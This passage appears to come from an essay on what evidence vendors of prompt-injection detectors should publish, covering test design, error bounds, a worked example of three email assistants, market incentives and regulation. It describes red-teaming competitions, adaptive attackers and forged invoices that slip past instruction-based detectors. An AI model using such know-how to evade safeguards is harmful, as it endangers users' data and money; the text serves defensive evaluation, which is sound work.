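| Scenarios and tries | Ten tries at each of 72 scenarios are weaker evidence than one try at each of 720. |
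| Success rate by number of tries, with bounds | Attackers rarely stop after one try, and a small test can miss a serious weakness. |
| False positives | A detector that blocks everything stops every attack. Ideally the vendor would show both error rates at every setting. |
| Who ran the test and who paid | The payer may have chosen the tester, the attacks and which results to publish. |
| Expiry date | Products change, and attackers improve. |
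| Residual risk | Someone at the buyer's organisation has to accept what remains, and can't do so without knowing what it is. |

Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without announcing it, so even researchers may not know which version they tested. A vendor that can't freeze a version for its customers can at least tell them when something important changes.

When describing the attack method, the vendor should name the system the attackers practised on. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a contest with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, in which at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern.

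Bounds matter because a percentage doesn't show how many attacks were tested. A vendor that blocked 99 of 100 attacks and one that blocked 990 of 1,000 can both advertise 99%. If the attacks were independent, the usual 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is 4.7% for the first vendor and 1.7% for the second.

The buyer also needs to know how many tests the vendor ran. Suppose a detector misses 3% of attacks on average. In a test of 100 attacks, it has about a one in five chance of catching at least 99. If the vendor runs five such tests, the chance that at least one gives that result is about two in three. The vendor could then publish only that test without stating anything false.

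ETSI's April specification recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, so a robustness result should expire at the next major update. If there is no major update within a fixed period, perhaps six months, the result should expire anyway, because better attacking models can make an unchanged product less secure.

Anthropic already publishes much of this for auto mode. Its post gives the versions of both coding agents in the Trajectory Labs test, the date, the number of scenarios and tries, and who commissioned the work. It also states that the testers used their own browser connection, so the results don't reflect any safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. But the post gives no bounds, false positive rate or expiry date, and doesn't state how much the attackers knew about auto mode.

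In October, Anthropic added a note to the post announcing that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. The post specifies that its data covers only Claude Code. Without that sentence, readers could easily have applied the figures to apps outside the study.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A measured-rate claim needs all ten items. Vendors that make other kinds of claim need somewhat different evidence.

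A guarantee needs the same support as a claim to be "secure by design", plus a list of its assumptions. Testing is still useful for finding mistakes in the code. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't break the claim, which is fair to vendors, although the attack may show that the defence is of limited use. Rehberger's attack on auto mode is outside the threat model if one accepts Anthropic's definition of prompt injection.

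A comparative claim needs results for both products from the same test, and it should disclose any differences in how the testers set them up. In the Trajectory Labs comparison, OpenAI's model ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Anthropic's models ran at "high". Anthropic discloses this, so readers can judge whether the difference favored either side. If the claim compares a product with human review, the vendor also needs to test people doing that review, as Anthropic did.

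A best-effort claim needs the least evidence. The vendor should show that some attack works without the measure and works less often with it. A vendor with only a static test could write that in March its detector blocked 495 of the 500 attacks on a named list, and that nobody has yet tested it against attackers who adapt. This is less impressive than "blocks 99% of attacks", but a buyer can check it and knows what hasn't been tested.

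### Three email assistants and one claim

Suppose a vendor offers the letting agency a detector that "blocks 99% of attacks" and provides no other evidence. The agency is considering three assistants. One only summarises email, another can also send it, and the third can also pay invoices. In a year the agency receives 30,000 genuine emails and, say, 100 attacks. If the claim holds for those attacks, an average of one a year will get past the detector, and the chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

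This is probably acceptable for the assistant that only summarises. As long as the program showing the summary doesn't load external images, an attack can do little more than mislead a member of staff, who can open the original email. The most important missing fact is the false positive rate. If the detector blocks 1% of harmless messages, it will keep 300 genuine emails from the assistant each year, and one of them might report a gas leak. The agency would then do better to have the detector label suspicious emails instead of blocking them, or to do without it. If the detector blocks only 0.01%, it will affect about three emails a year, and the agency could reasonably buy it.

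The assistant that can send email could leak a tenant's bank details, and nobody can take back an email that has reached a stranger. For this assistant, the agency most needs to know what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If the 99% figure comes from testing a fixed list of attacks, an attacker who adapts could do much better.

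Suppose instead that the vendor gave informed attackers 100 tries at each of 300 varied scenarios, and they broke none. Counting each scenario once, the bound would be about 1%. The agency might then let the assistant send routine replies to existing tenants. If the vendor had tested only the fixed list, the agency should have staff send every message.

David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. Their early failures may reveal the attempt, unless they test the attacks elsewhere first.

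The assistant that pays invoices raises a different problem, because the vendor's definition of an attack may exclude the fraud the agency is most likely to face. A forged invoice can have a believable amount, a new bank account and no instruction to the model. If the vendor tested only prompt injections that contain instructions, the detector could block 99% of them and still let every forged invoice through. The agency should not connect the assistant to its bank until it knows what the vendor tested.

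Even if the test did include forged invoices, the agency would need to know the most it could lose. David C suggests assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. If the assistant can pay up to £20,000 at a time, one successful fraud a year could cost £20,000. A detector that blocks 99.9% would reduce the average loss to £2,000 a year. If the agency instead keeps the original detector and uses ordinary code to limit each payment to £500, the average loss is at most £500 a year. The loss may be higher in practice because a fraudster who succeeds once will probably try again, so the agency also needs a daily limit on total payments.

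### Why honest reports are rare

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His example was used cars, but the argument also fits detectors well. Suppose half the detectors on sale are worth £10,000 a year to a buyer and half are worth £2,000. A buyer who can't tell which is which will pay no more than the average, £6,000. If a good detector costs £7,000 to build and test, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Buyers then learn to expect a poor detector and offer only £2,000.

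A year in which the agency notices no attacks is only weak evidence that its detector works, whereas a used-car buyer finds out when the car breaks down. Vendors therefore have little to lose by overclaiming, and they can lose sales by being candid. A company that publishes "misses 20% of adaptive attacks" has to compete with one that advertises "prevents prompt injection", even if the second company's product misses 90%.

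Buyers can't judge a model's security by its general ability either. CAISI found that the models in the competition differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded against them, and that more capable models weren't consistently more secure. It sees comparative security tests as a way to inform people choosing a model. Such tests would also help vendors of secure models, who could show that their products were worth the higher price.

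Akerlof also discussed warranties as a remedy. If a vendor promises to cover losses when an attack gets past its detector, the promise costs more the worse the detector is, so a vendor with a poor product will hesitate to make it. However, it is difficult to prove that a particular attack got past the detector and caused the loss. The agency would need good logs, and the contract would have to define an attack carefully.

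Cost is a more sympathetic reason for not publishing a full report. CAISI's staff spent several days just repairing and extending an existing benchmark, and skilled human attackers are expensive. A small company may not be able to afford a contest with hundreds of participants. But one test can serve every customer, so a £50,000 test for a product with 1,000 customers costs £50 per customer. If every customer ran its own test, they would spend far more in total and most would do it less well. A company that can't afford the test can still make a best-effort claim. It can also make it easy for outsiders to try attacks on its product, as Nasr and colleagues recommend to academics, and some researchers will do so for free.

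The ten items, like a threat model, include no attack text. A vendor that considers even its attack method too sensitive to publish could show it to an independent tester and publish the rest.

A harder problem is that a test which influences sales becomes a target. Vendors will train their products on its attacks, and scores will rise faster than security does. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 against testing a defence with the attacks used to train it, and Nasr and colleagues don't want their attacks to become a target either. Testers can keep some attacks secret from the vendor, as Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs did with Anthropic, and replace them regularly.

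The report could become a target in the same way. A vendor could hire a weak attacker for an afternoon and still fill in all ten items. The budget item would show how short the test was, but only a reader with some experience would recognise that the attacker was weak. Buyers therefore have good reason to prefer testers who have broken other products, and to ask what those products were.

### Law, audits and contracts

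In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement says that tests show a 99% success rate, the company must have those tests. When a claim doesn't mention any particular evidence, the Commission considers, among other things, how much harm a false claim would do, how much the evidence would cost, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider sufficient. Experts on adversarial attacks have held since at least 2019 that testing a defense against fixed attacks isn't enough. A company that has done only such tests would probably struggle to justify the claim that its product "prevents prompt injection".

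The Commission applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, the company had trained the model for academic writing, and independent tests found it 53% accurate on general text. The final order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

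A prompt injection detector can have the same fault if the vendor measured its rate on one kind of attack and customers face another. But the Commission usually acts after people have relied on a claim, and it can pursue only a few companies. It also doesn't ask for evidence behind vague praise, so a vendor might avoid having to provide any by replacing "blocks 99%" with "robust", which would leave buyers with even less information.

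The EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Article 13 requires their instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. That covers part of the minimum report, although the law doesn't set a number for "appropriate". The high-risk category includes software that filters job applications, so it would cover many CV screeners but probably not the letting agency's email assistant. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026.

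An outside auditor with access to a company's records could find evidence that buyers never see, such as how many tests the company ran and whether it published only the best results. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. It isn't clear that these auditors will examine claims about products. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, a month after the hiring deadline. The agreement is also voluntary, and it leaves out Microsoft, AWS and the smaller companies that sell detectors.

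The letting agency can act sooner through its contracts. ETSI already requires organisations that follow its standard to carry out due diligence on outside providers. The agency could ask for the ten items before it signs, and write the answers into the contract along with a duty for the vendor to report any major change. A small agency has little bargaining power over Google or AWS, but a bank or a government department has much more. Once a vendor has written the report for one of them, sharing it with everyone else would take almost no extra work.
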